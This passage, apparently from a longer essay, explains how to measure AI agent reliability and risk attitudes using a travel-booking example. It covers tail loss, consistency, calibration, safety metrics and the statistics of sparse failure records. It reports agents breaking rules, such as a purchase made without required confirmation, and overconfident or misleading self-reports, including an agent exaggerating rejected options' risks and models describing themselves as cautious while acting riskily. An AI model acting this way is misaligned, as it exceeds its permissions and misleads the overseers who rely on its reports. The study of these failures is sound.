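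These averages are tail losses. Tail loss, which economists also call conditional value at risk, is the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. To compute it from a record of n trips, the developer sorts the losses from largest to smallest, picks a share α such as 5%, and averages the first m = α · n of them:

Tail loss = (L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₘ) / m.

A developer could instead publish a percentile, such as the cost that 95% of trips do not exceed. Here that would leave out missed flights, which are what the traveller worries about. With all three agents, fewer than 5% of travellers miss their flights, so the percentiles would be $50, $32 and $20, which are only the costs of waiting. Tail loss includes all costs beyond the cut-off, so it reflects the missed flights.

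The result depends heavily on the share α:

| Trips included | Cautious | Moderate | Risk-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $52 | $40 | $36 |
| Costliest 50% | $54 | $48 | $52 |
| Costliest 5% | $90 | $192 | $340 |
| Costliest 1% | $250 | $432 | $420 |
| Costliest 0.5% | $450 | $432 | $420 |

In the bottom row, every trip in the tail is now a missed flight, and the cautious agent looks worst because its travellers had also waited longest. A developer who picks the share of trips counted as the tail after seeing the results can make any of the three agents look best, so the developer should fix the share in advance or publish results for several. Chance also affects very narrow tails more, because they contain few trips (the worst 0.5% of 1,000 trips is five).

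A traveller who cares about both the average and the tail can weight them. The risk-neutral agent is best for her if the 5% tail loss gets less than about 3% of the weight, and the moderate agent is best between 3% and about 10%. Above that the cautious agent is best, so a fairly mild dislike of bad trips justifies the longer waits.

Someone who doesn't mind risk may also want the cautious agent if a missed flight would cost her more than $400. The moderate agent has the lowest average cost when a missed flight costs between $600 and $1,200, and the cautious agent does above $1,200. Developers can't know what a missed flight would cost each user, so they should publish missed flights and waiting times separately, alongside any figure that combines them.

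Tail loss also suits some kinds of risk aversion better than others. It fits the people Clatterbuck and colleagues concentrate on, who care more about avoiding the worst outcomes than about getting the best ones. They also describe people who dislike bets with unknown odds, and who would want to see how accurate the agent's probabilities have been. Still others ignore extremely improbable outcomes, so a tail loss dominated by one freak disaster in 10,000 trips would be of little use to them.

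### Twelve reliability metrics

Calculating tail loss requires a figure for the loss from each outcome, but for many tasks a developer knows only whether the agent succeeded. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton University paper presented at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, shows how much a developer can still measure in such cases. It takes four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. It then defines twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores better.

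Outcome consistency measures whether repeated attempts at the same task end the same way. The developer runs each of T tasks several times, computes the success rate p̂ₜ for each task, and takes

C_out = (1/T) Σ (2p̂ₜ − 1)².

A task contributes 1 to the score if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Two agents can therefore both succeed in 60% of attempts but get different scores. A steady agent that always completes three tasks out of five and always fails the other two scores 1. An erratic agent that completes every task in three attempts out of five scores 0.04. Users of the steady agent can learn which tasks to do themselves, but the erratic agent could fail at any task, so two passengers with identical refund requests may get different answers.

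The consistency score needs to be reported with a success rate, because an agent that fails every task is perfectly consistent. The score is also too high when there are few runs per task. An agent whose success depended on a coin flip should score 0, but with five runs per task it would average 0.2, because five flips are often lopsided.

Three further consistency metrics measure how much an agent varies from run to run in the kinds of action it takes, the order in which it takes them, and its use of money, time and computing. Rabanser and colleagues accept that varied methods can be a virtue, for example in creative work, and that developers may then leave these metrics out.

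To measure robustness, the developer changes the conditions, divides the new success rate by the ordinary one, and caps the result at 1. If an agent completes 80% of bookings normally and 72% when users type hastily, its robustness to rewording is 0.9. Separate scores cover technical faults and harmless changes in data formats, such as dates written differently.

The metrics of predictability use the agent's confidence. After each task i the agent states a probability cᵢ that it succeeded, and the outcome yᵢ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Calibration is agreement between the two on average. The developer sorts the tasks into bins by stated confidence and, in each bin b, compares the average confidence c̄_b with the share of successes ȳ_b. With n_b of the N tasks in bin b,

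P_cal = 1 − Σ (n_b/N) · |ȳ_b − c̄_b|.

Discrimination is the ability to tell likely successes from likely failures. The developer forms every possible pair of one success and one failure, and counts the share of pairs in which the success had the higher confidence. The Brier score reflects both qualities:

P_Brier = 1 − (1/T) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)².

A variation on an example from the paper shows why calibration is not enough. Two agents each complete seven tasks out of ten. The first states 70% confidence every time, so its calibration is a perfect 1, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which bookings to check. The second states 95% for the tasks it completed and 30% for those it failed. Its calibration is only about 0.88, because all of the "95%" tasks succeeded and none of the "30%" tasks did. The second agent's confidence is still plainly more useful, and the Brier score reflects this,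 with 0.97 for the second agent and 0.79 for the first.

The Brier score also rewards honesty. If an agent has a 70% chance of success and says so, its average penalty is 0.21. If it claims to be certain of success, the average penalty rises to 0.30. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule.

The safety metrics concern rules that the agent must follow whatever the task, such as checking a caller's identity or charging the right amount. Compliance is the share of tasks in which the agent broke none of them. If vᵢ is the set of violations in task i,

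S_comp = (1/N) Σ 1[vᵢ = ∅],

where the bracket counts 1 for a task with no violations and 0 otherwise. Harm severity concerns only the tasks with violations:

S_harm = 1 − E[wᵢ | vᵢ ≠ ∅].

Here wᵢ is the weight of the worst violation in the task (0.25 if it is low, 0.5 if medium and 1 if high), and E is the average. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in four tasks out of 100, with three low violations and one high. Compliance is 0.96. The average weight across those four tasks is 1.75/4, or about 0.44, so harm severity is about 0.56. Rabanser and colleagues cite a failure in practice in which OpenAI's Operator agent broke a rule of this kind by making a purchase without asking for the required confirmation.

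### Why safety stays out of the overall score

Rabanser and colleagues combine the two safety metrics into one figure, 1 − (1 − S_comp)(1 − S_harm), where 1 − S_comp is the probability of a violation and 1 − S_harm is its average severity. They report this figure separately from the overall reliability score, which averages only consistency, robustness and predictability. They measure predictability with the Brier score.

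Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as a hard constraint, so gains elsewhere cannot offset a decline in it. They reason that safety failures are rare and extreme, so averaging safety with other qualities would hide them. An agent that does something catastrophic in one task out of 100 has a safety score of 0.99. If safety were one of four equal parts of the overall score, those catastrophes would lower the total by only 0.0025, and the developer could offset that by raising robustness to rewording by 0.03.

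This only partly solves the problem, because the safety score is an average. Four mild violations in 100 tasks give the same score as one severe violation, 0.99, because a severe violation weighs only four times as much as a mild one. Few travellers would consider an emptied bank account equivalent to four small billing errors. Developers should therefore also publish the number of violations at each level of severity, as Rabanser and colleagues do for one of their benchmarks, and the tail loss where they can estimate the harm in money.

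### How 15 models performed

Rabanser and colleagues applied the metrics to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA contains 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent works in customer service and talks to a simulated user. They used 26 of the original 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, after other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

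Each model attempted each task five times. Where possible, the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in how models pick words, so that any remaining variation came from sources such as server load. They also gave the models five paraphrases of each task, with typos and abbreviations, changed the format of data and tools, and simulated technical faults, such as timeouts, in 20% of the agent's tool calls.

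Success rates rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low, so agents often failed tasks they had shown they could do. They tended to pick similar actions from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a more capable model has more ways to tackle a problem.

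Most models handled technical faults well, though the test was mild. In the published procedure, up to three retries fix about 90% of the simulated faults, so only about 2% of calls fail permanently. Rewording requests caused more trouble, and on GAIA several models did markedly worse when the same request was phrased casually.

Calibration improved in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models, but much more on GAIA than on τ-bench, the benchmark closer to travel booking. Every model was severely overconfident on τ-bench, and only the stated confidence of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 helped distinguish the tasks they had completed correctly from those they hadn't, and then only modestly. With the other models, a traveller would have gained little by checking only the bookings for which her agent reported low confidence.

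The newest models broke fewer rules, and severe violations were rare. The commonest violation was getting money wrong, for example by refunding too much.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that improving models would make these metrics redundant only at perfect accuracy, when an agent is automatically consistent and can safely claim full confidence. Models have not reached that level on realistic tasks, and below it, two equally accurate agents can fail in very different ways. A more serious concern is that the study covers only two benchmarks, runs each with a single set of supporting software, and relies on a language model to judge safety. Its scores are also not failure rates in everyday use, because the benchmark tasks are not a sample of users' actual requests.

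### Succeeding every time

Because people use agents repeatedly, an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks can still be likely to fail at least once. If the tasks are independent, its chance of completing ten in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. After seven tasks, it is more likely than not that at least one has failed. To have a 90% chance of completing all ten, an agent would need a success rate of about 99% on each.

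Small differences between the travel agents grow over repeated trips in the same way. Over 40 trips, a traveller has an 18% chance of missing at least one flight with the cautious agent, 55% with the moderate one and 80% with the risk-neutral one. Someone who flies every week may find those figures easier to act on than the per-trip rates of 0.5%, 2% and 4%.

AI researchers use two similar-looking measures for repeated attempts at the same task. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. Pass@k suits a programmer who can try several solutions and keep one that works. An airline that must treat every passenger correctly needs pass^k. If pₜ is the chance of success on task t, then

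pass^k = (1/T) Σ pₜᵏ.

Two agents with the same success rate can have very different pass^k scores. Suppose one agent always completes the same 90% of tasks and always fails the rest, while another has a 90% chance of completing any task. For ten attempts at the same task, pass^k is 90% for the first agent and 35% for the second. If a user brings ten different tasks picked at random, both agents have a 35% chance of completing them all. A developer who reports repeated success should therefore specify whether the agent repeated one task or did several different tasks.

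The multiplication also assumes that failures are independent, and they may not be. A developer might have a second agent check each booking and reason that if each agent overlooks 10% of errors, both will overlook only 1%. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their failure rates gave the wrong answer. In the worst case, the checker would overlook every error the first agent made.

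Repeated success matters more when nobody reviews an agent's work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be a useful assistant if someone reviews its work, yet be unacceptable if it acts on its own.

### Good decisions and good luck

Most of the metrics so far depend on outcomes. People who judge decisions this way are prone to outcome bias, the tendency to think better or worse of a decision because of its result, even if nobody could have known that result in advance. The options and stated probabilities in the record guard against this bias, and the developer can also use them to calculate how much of a trip's cost was due to luck.

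On a day when there are roadworks near the airport, the risk-neutral agent estimates that the traveller has a 10% chance of missing her flight if she arrives 60 minutes early and a 2% chance if she arrives 96 minutes early. By its own estimates, the short wait has an expected cost of $20 + 0.10 × $400 = $60, and the longer wait has an expected cost of $40. The agent chooses the short wait anyway. Traffic is light, and the traveller catches her flight at a total cost of $20.

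The next day the agent faces the same odds and correctly chooses the longer wait, but an accident closes the road, the traveller misses her flight, and the trip costs $432. A metric based on outcomes would rate the agent very highly for the first day and very poorly for the second.

The developer can split the difference between the actual cost and the lowest expected cost into two parts:

actual cost − lowest expected cost = luck + decision error,

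where luck is the actual cost minus the expected cost of the chosen option, and decision error is the expected cost of the chosen option minus the lowest expected cost available. On the first day luck was $20 − $60 = −$40 and the decision error was $60 − $40 = $20. On the second day luck was $392 and the decision error was zero.

If the agent's probabilities are well calibrated, luck averages to roughly zero over many trips, while decision errors add up. For the cautious agent, the developer would compare each choice with the option a cautious traveller would want, which isn't always the one with the lowest expected cost.

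The method relies on the agent's own probabilities, which can be wrong in a way that makes its choices look better than they are. If the agent always claims that the option it picked has a 1% risk, its decision errors will look small. A calibration check can reveal this once there are enough trips to compare the claimed risks with the missed flights. Exaggerated risks for the options it rejects are much harder to detect, because no traveller takes those options.

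The confidence scores that Rabanser and colleagues collected can't fill this role, because the agents gave them after finishing a task, to rate how likely it was that they had done it correctly. An AI agent booking a trip may be 99% sure that it bought the right ticket and still think the traveller has an 8% chance of missing her connection, so the record needs both figures.

Some errors cause no harm, so measuring harm alone misses them. Rabanser and colleagues imagine an airline agent that skips an identity check because the caller has volunteered a booking reference. The caller is the real passenger, so no harm follows, but a thief who guessed a reference could get access the same way. Pan and colleagues similarly count a right answer reached by unsound reasoning as a failure. That standard is harder to enforce because, as they note, the reasoning a model writes down may not be what produced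 its answer.

### Does a "cautious" agent act cautiously?

A developer may sell an agent as cautious when it is not. Language models acquire attitudes to risk during training, before a developer uses them to build a product such as a travel agent. So the developer has to find out what those attitudes are and whether its own instructions or training have changed them.

Rethink Priorities, which first proposed a menu of agents, has started to measure them. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a sure number of tokens and a 50% chance of winning 20, which is worth ten tokens on average. By varying the sure amount from five to 15, they found each model's certainty equivalent, the sure amount at which it is indifferent between the two options. A figure below ten means that the model gives up expected winnings for safety.

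The figure rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which the authors count as perfect risk neutrality. They found that newer models are generally more risk-neutral, seemingly because they more often just calculate the expected value. GPT-5.6 Sol's choices depended surprisingly little on the stakes or even on legal constraints. Claude Opus 5 was more averse to risk and responded more to context, and Opus 5.5 was so averse that it often refused to choose.

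Opus 5 was also less stable than the other three frontier models. Its certainty equivalent moved by almost 1.5 tokens when the researchers presented the sure amounts together instead of one at a time, while theirs did not move. (The paper calls Opus 5 "more stable", but its figures measure variation, so higher numbers mean less stability.) Because Opus 5's attitude to risk depends on how the question is laid out, it is a poor basis for a label.

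Earlier studies found different risk attitudes. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) found that 50 models ranged from extremely cautious to risk-loving, and that models from the same family could differ greatly. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) used choices among investments and found every model risk-averse. The studies used different models and methods, so some disagreement is unsurprising. A developer can't safely assume that a model's risk attitude in one of these studies holds for airport transfers.

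Caution can also come from pessimism. An agent that sends travellers to the airport far too early may dislike risk, or it may be risk-neutral and believe that travellers miss one flight in five. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) separates these explanations by measuring both how dangerous a model judges a situation to be and what it then does. A travel agent's stated probabilities can be compared with its choices in the same way. The distinction matters because better data would correct a pessimistic agent's beliefs, and it would then stop being cautious.

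**Instructions.** The easiest way to make an agent cautious is to tell it to be cautious. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, tried this on six small open models, using a 13-question test of financial risk tolerance. The same cautious instruction lowered every model's score, but by very different amounts. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 25.64 to 14.69, which counts as low risk tolerance, while Qwen2.5-MATH-7B fell only from 27.84 to 24.96 and stayed "average".

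Instructions to be cautious can also change behaviour where caution serves no purpose. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) put models into auctions where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. In standard theory, the best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you, whatever your attitude to risk. Models told to be risk-averse underbid by 4.71 on average, compared with 2.67 without the instruction. An AI travel agent told to be careful might similarly turn down a cheap, fully refundable fare.

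Wang and colleagues also showed their models up to 40 sample choices made by someone with a particular risk attitude, but the models did not learn to match that attitude. A stronger model may do better. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 either people's own choices among risky options or instructions those people had written for it. On average, it predicted what people wanted better from their choices than from their instructions, though this varied a lot from person to person.

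Further training worked best for Wang and colleagues, who used a formula for a chosen risk attitude to generate choices and trained the models on them. With the better of their two training methods, the models matched the formula on 85% to 98% of new choices. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* also reports a close match to preset targets.

The models had trained on money lotteries, however, and their attitudes to health, social and ethical risks changed much less than their attitudes to financial ones. Training for more risk-taking also lowered the models' estimates of how dangerous situations were. A developer who adjusts an AI travel agent's risk attitude this way may therefore also make its forecasts less accurate.

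Training for other purposes can also change a model's attitude to risk. Ouyang and colleagues trained five models on fewer than 200 examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers, and the models became more risk-averse. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score lowered its risk appetite by 2% to 8%. The change persisted even when the researchers told the models to take risks. A safety update could therefore make a risk-neutral agent cautious without anyone intending it, which is another reason to treat each update as a new version.

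Asking an agent about itself is not a reliable way to check how it takes risks. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) altered the internal activity of four small open models while the models answered questionnaires or played games of risk. Alterations derived from descriptions of a risk-taking personality changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests and the play in none of 40. Alterations derived from a model's own choices in a game changed its play in all 16 tests but barely affected its answers. Combining alterations could make a model describe itself as more cautious while it took more risks.

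Lottery questions at least involve choices, but they are quite different from booking travel. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that their results may not predict how a model behaves as an agent. They also tested only even odds, while the travel agents face risks of 0.5% to 4%. People often treat small probabilities differently from large ones, and models may too.

The developer can avoid these difficulties by testing the label on trips. It gives all three agents the same requests and calculates how much waiting each one accepts to prevent a missed flight. In the example, the cautious agent's travellers wait 54 minutes longer than the moderate agent's and miss 1.5 percentage points fewer flights, or 60 hours of waiting for each missed flight prevented. The same comparison between the moderate and risk-neutral agents gives 30 hours. If the agent sold as cautious accepted no more waiting than the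 moderate one, it would not deserve its label, even if it used cautious language.

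## How much a record of a given length can show

The comparisons so far assumed that the developer knows how often each agent's travellers miss their flights. In practice the developer has only a sample of trips, and its results depend partly on luck. The risk-neutral agent's travellers miss 4% of their flights, but there is a 13% chance that none will miss a flight in the first 50 trips. Before drawing conclusions from a record, the developer has to work out which true rates could plausibly have produced it.

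### Records without a failure

Suppose the cautious agent has handled 300 trips and nobody has missed a flight. The true rate of missed flights, p, is surely still above zero. If the trips are independent, n trips all go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 2%, all 300 trips would go well only 0.2% of the time, so the developer can practically rule that rate out. If p were 0.5%, they would all go well 22% of the time, so that rate remains quite possible.

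By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate left satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. After 300 trips with no missed flights, the limit is 3/300, or 1%, so the agent may still cause one traveller in 100 to miss a flight. The 1% is an upper limit with 95% confidence, not a best guess at the rate. The method sets the limit below the true rate at most one time in 20.

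The developer would need 600 trips without a missed flight to claim a rate below 0.5%. But an agent whose true rate is 0.5% has only a 5% chance of doing this, so a developer with a good but imperfect agent will usually have some failures to allow for. One missed flight raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, two raise it to 6.3 and three to 7.8. If one of the 300 travellers had missed her flight, the limit would have been about 1.6%.

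### Telling two agents apart

A developer who offers a menu of agents also has to show that they differ. Suppose it tests the moderate agent (2%) and the risk-neutral one (4%) on 200 trips each. It should expect the moderate agent to miss four flights and the risk-neutral one to miss eight, but in about 9% of such tests the risk-neutral agent would miss fewer.

To plan a better test, the developer has to choose two error rates. The significance level, usually 5%, is the chance of declaring a difference between agents that are in fact equal. The power, for which 80% is a common choice, is the chance of detecting a difference that exists. The number of trips then follows from the standard error, which measures how much the gap between the two observed rates varies by chance. With n trips per agent it is

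SE = √{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n}.

At 5% significance, an observed gap counts as real only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap were exactly that wide, half of all tests would miss it. For 80% of tests to detect it, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors wider, or 2.8 in total. Solving for n gives

n = 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)² = 7.84 × 0.058 / 0.0004 ≈ 1,140.

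The answer depends mostly on the size of the gap:

| Rates to tell apart | Trips per agent |
|---|---|
| 2% and 6% | 370 |
| 2% and 4% | 1,140 |
| 2% and 3% | 3,800 |
| 2% and 2.5% | 13,800 |

Estimating the average wait takes far fewer trips than estimating the rate of missed flights, because every trip adds information about waiting while only one in 50 or so involves a missed flight. If waits typically vary by about 30 minutes from one trip to the next, 100 trips are enough to estimate the average to within six minutes. An early record will therefore show the cautious agent's long waits much more precisely than its reduction in missed flights. A developer who publishes after 100 trips may make the cautious agent look like a bad choice simply because the record is too short to show the benefit.

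### Failures that come in groups

The figure of 1,140 assumes that missed flights are independent of one another. Storms and strikes break that assumption because they affect many travellers at once. As an extreme case, suppose the 300 clean trips took place on 15 days, with 20 travellers a day, and that people miss flights only in storms, when all 20 miss theirs. The record then contains only 15 independent observations, one for each day, and the true rate of missed flights could still be as high as 18%.

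In milder cases, statisticians measure the dependence with a correlation, ρ. Suppose the rate is 2% and ρ is 0.1 within each group of 20 travellers who share a day's weather. Once one traveller in a group has missed her flight, each of the others has about a 12% chance of missing theirs. For groups of m trips, the developer has to multiply the required number of trips by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

which here is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. Telling a 2% rate from a 4% rate then takes about 3,300 trips per agent.

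Adding more trips on the same day soon provides little new information. If the outcomes of same-day trips have a correlation of 0.1, even 5,000 of them give no more information than ten independent trips. The developer learns more by spreading the trips over many days and airports. Running both agents on the same days also helps, because a storm then adds missed flights to both records and its effect partly cancels when they are compared.

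*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) lists several sources of dependence that AI services also add, including retrieved documents and stored results that many requests share. If the travel agents all consult the same outdated airport map, every traveller who changes terminals there may run late. Zhao warns that 2,000 dependent responses can therefore contain far less information than 2,000 independent ones.

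Pan and colleagues found that clustering changed one of their conclusions about self-driving cars in California. Over the two years they studied, Waymo's disengagements per mile fell by about 2% a month, which looked like weak evidence of improvement. But the monthly counts had about twice the variance that independent events would produce. When they widened the margins of error to match, they could not distinguish Waymo's trend from no change. They could still distinguish the steeper monthly falls at Cruise (7%) and Pony AI (14%) from no change after the same correction.

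### Rare and grave failures

Track records are least informative about the worst failures, because these are usually rare. The classic calculation comes from Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. They asked how far self-driving cars would have to drive to prove themselves against human drivers, who in 2013 had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads. By the rule of three, the cars would need 3 / 0.0000000109 miles without a death, or about 275 million. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. (Waymo's 271 million driverless miles come close to that distance, but the calculation requires that nobody died on any of them.)

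Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances for cars that do sometimes fail, and for less serious events:

| To show with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the rate is no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| What the rate is, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
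| That the rate is 20% below the human one (80% power) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The middle row follows from the fact that the precision of an estimated failure rate depends on the number of failures in the record. To estimate a rate to within 20%, the developer needs about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 failures, however many trips or miles that takes. A safer agent takes longer to accumulate that many failures. The risk-neutral travel agent would need about 2,400 trips, and the cautious one about 19,000.

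The same fleet would take about 500 years to drive the 11 billion miles in the bottom row, partly because the improvement is so small. By the same formula, cars that halved the death rate could demonstrate that improvement in about 1.1 billion miles. But the estimates are optimistic in treating the human rate as known and fixed, as Kalra and Paddock point out. That rate is itself an estimate, and it had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994.

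The same arithmetic applies to an AI travel agent that might empty a customer's bank account once in 100,000 trips. A record of 3,000 trips has a 97% chance of containing no such case, and the developer would need 300,000 clean trips to show that the rate is no higher than that. Rabanser and colleagues cite a far stricter target from aviation, the American regulator's goal of at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. A thousand aircraft flying nonstop would need about 340 years to show that they meet it.

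For failures like these, developers need evidence from outside the record. A travel agent whose payment card has a €300 limit cannot lose €5,000, and the developer can know this before the agent books any trips. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes a method for combining such knowledge with test results, and compares its answers with Kalra and Paddock's. The method starts from a modest statement of belief, for example that an engineer is 80% confident that a failure rate is below one in 1,000. Many detailed sets of beliefs would fit that statement, and the method uses whichever leads to the least favourable conclusion from the test results. This guards against hidden optimism in the details, but the conclusion still depends on how good the engineer's reasons for the 80% are.

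### The best of many records

People rarely look at one record in isolation. They compare several and pick the best, and this makes the winning record misleading even if everyone is honest. Suppose ten companies each sell an agent with a true rate of 3% and each publishes a record of 200 trips. On average, the best of the ten records will have a rate of about 1.3% and the worst about 5%. A traveller who picks the winner will think she has found an agent that is more than twice as good as the average, and she will still miss 3% of her flights. (A developer could exploit this by testing ten versions and publishing only the best record, but it takes no dishonesty for the effect to arise.)

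Longer records reduce the problem. With 2,000 trips each, the best of the ten would average about 2.4%. Testing the winner again removes the problem, because good luck on the first 200 trips doesn't affect the next 200, which will average 3%.

Where nobody can collect new trips, statisticians use shrinkage, which means moving each agent's rate towards the average for its group:

estimate = w × own rate + (1 − w) × group average.

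The weight w depends on how much the agents truly differ compared with how much luck makes them appear to differ:

w = (true spread)² / [(true spread)² + (spread due to chance)²].

If ten agents each handle 200 trips and all have a true miss rate of 3%, chance alone gives their observed rates a standard deviation of about 1.2 percentage points. Suppose their travellers missed 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8 and 10 flights. The observed rates run from 1.5% to 5%, but their standard deviation is only about 1.05 points, less than chance alone would produce. The developer therefore has no evidence that the agents differ, so w is zero and the best estimate for every agent is 3%.

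If the agents did differ, with a true spread of one percentage point, w would be 1² / (1² + 1.2²), or about 0.41. An agent with an observed rate of 1.3% would then have an estimated rate of about 2.3%. If its observed rate were still 1.3% after 2,000 trips, w would be 0.87 and the estimate would be 1.5%, because luck affects a longer record less.

Shrinkage underrates an agent that really is exceptional, because it moves that agent's rate towards the average along with the rates of the lucky ones. It also requires a sensible choice of group. If the ten agents include both cautious and risk-neutral ones, their common average describes neither kind, so the developer should shrink each agent's rate towards the average for agents with the same risk profile.

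### Which past trips are relevant

A reference class is the group of past cases used to predict a new one. A traveller about to use the moderate agent could look at its rate of missed flights for all trips, for trips from her home airport, or for winter trips from her home airport with a child, and these rates may differ. Suppose 80% of the agent's trips start at large airports, where the rate is 1%, and 20% start at small airports, where it is 6%. The overall rate is then 2%, although hardly any traveller faces a 2% risk.

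Zhao therefore argues that reliability is a property of an AI system and a particular group of users together. In one calculation he cites, GPT-4o answered 90.9% of questions correctly on one reading comprehension test and 55.2% on another. Someone whose questions resemble the first test nine times out of ten, and the second test otherwise, can expect about 87% correct answers, while someone using the same model with the opposite mix can expect about 59%.

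Anyone who publishes a rate should therefore specify whom and what it covers. In Zhao's example, a customer-service system handles billing disputes. The company accepts a given version only if it can be 95% confident that, for customers with a stated mix of requests, fewer than 2.5% of conversations end in a serious failure. By the rule of three, about 120 representative conversations without a serious failure would be enough.

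Narrower classes are more relevant but contain fewer trips. The moderate agent may have 10,000 trips in total, 2,000 from small airports and six from this traveller's airport on a Friday in January. Six trips show almost nothing, even if they match hers perfectly. It is reasonable to divide the record only by facts that are known before the trip and that change the rate substantially, and to stop when the groups become too small to show whether their rates differ. No formula settles the choice of class, and that choice can affect the result. Kalra and Paddock counted motorcyclists, whose death rate per mile is about 20 times the overall rate, among human drivers. Leaving them out would lower the human rate and increase the distance self-driving cars must cover to demonstrate their safety.

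Unusually difficult trips are useful for finding faults, but their failure rate is a poor guide to the rate almost any user should expect. Zhao describes a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 of those faults prevents one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many as fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years. A developer who knows how often difficult trips occur can still use them to estimate an ordinary failure rate by weighting them accordingly.

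**Agents fitted to one person.** The same reasoning could help with proxies, the agents that each represent one user and therefore have hardly any record. Zhao suggests partial pooling, which combines a small group's results with those of similar groups, giving more weight to the small group's own results as they accumulate. Suppose Kate, who booked the safe restaurant, has her own travel proxy. The developer can pool the records of other proxies whose users are about as cautious as Kate and fly from similar airports. Suppose that on average those users miss 2% of flights, with a spread of about 1.4 percentage points between users. The group average is then worth about 100 trips, and the estimate for Kate is

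(2 + her missed flights) / (100 + her trips).

After five trips without a miss, her estimated miss rate is 1.9%. With one miss in the five, it is 2.9%, which is far more sensible than the 20% those trips alone would give. After 100 trips with six misses, it is 4%, because by then her own results count as much as everyone else's.

This gives Kate a usable forecast from the start, but it assumes that the developer has fitted her proxy as well as it fitted the others. If her proxy is poorly fitted to her and takes risks that make her miss a flight on one trip in ten, there is still a 59% chance that she won't miss any on her first five trips. During those trips, she would be reassured by a figure pooled from agents that behave quite differently from hers.

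### New versions

When a developer updates an agent, the old record is evidence about a version that nobody uses any more. Some updates change almost nothing, but others change a lot. Zhao cites research that found substantial differences in behaviour between versions of ChatGPT released only months apart. It takes a long record to tell which kind of update has taken place. If an update raises the rate of missed flights from 2% to 3%, the developer needs about 3,800 trips with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

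Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, observe that practice after a change is often all or nothing, so that people either keep the old evidence in full or discard it. Medical statisticians have methods for doing something in between, which Chen, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *From priors to performance*, review. The simplest is the power prior, which gives old data a weight a between 0 and 1. For missed flights, this amounts to multiplying both the old trips n₀ and the old misses x₀ by a before adding the new ones:

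estimate = (a · x₀ + x) / (a · n₀ + n).

Suppose travellers missed 20 flights in 1,000 trips with the old version and nine in 300 trips with the new one. At a weight of 0.2, the old record counts as 200 trips with four misses, so the estimate is 13/500, or 2.6%. Using the old trips in full would give 2.2%, and ignoring them would give 3%. Chen and colleagues quote guidance from American drug regulators that allows for "down-weighting of earlier data relative to contemporaneous data".

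**Choosing the weight.** Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives the weight that best predicts new results. For a single rate it is

a = 1 / (2n₀D + 1),

where D measures how far apart the old and new outcome distributions are (their Kullback–Leibler divergence). If the true rate has risen from 2% to 3%, D is about 0.0019, and 1,000 old trips deserve a weight of about 0.2. As the old record gets longer, the weight falls, so that its total value never exceeds 1/(2D), or about 260 trips. If the rate has risen to 4%, the limit is only about 80. A developer with a million trips on the old version is then hardly better off than one with 1,000.

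The drawback of the formula is that the developer would need to know the new rate to calculate D. Reznik shows that a weight twice the ideal one reduces accuracy only slightly, so a rough guess is enough. The developer could base it on how much earlier updates changed the rate. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) recommends asking experts how much they expect a change to affect reliability, since old data do not reflect changes to a system, its use or its surroundings. Some methods instead calculate the weight from the new data. But a common method of this type discounts old evidence even when the update has changed nothing, as the title of *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) indicates.

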